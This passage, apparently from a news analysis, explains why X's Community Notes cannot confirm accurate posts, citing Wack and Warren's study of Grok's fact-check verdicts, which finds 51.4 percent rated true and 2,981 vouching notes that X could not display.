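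Community Notes can't directly correct mistakes like Grok's about Minab and Netanyahu, because X displays only notes that call a post misleading. A note could correct somebody who claimed that the Minab footage came from Pakistan, but it couldn't confirm the footage under the original post. Of the posts that Grok rated either true or false in Wack and Warren's study, it rated 51.4 percent true, and verdicts from another chatbot, Perplexity, matched most of a sample of Grok's. People who doubt a post are therefore about as likely to be doubting something accurate as something false. Wack and Warren also cite research in which confirming accurate information strengthened belief in it. Contributors wrote 2,981 notes vouching for posts that users had asked Grok about, but X could display none of them.
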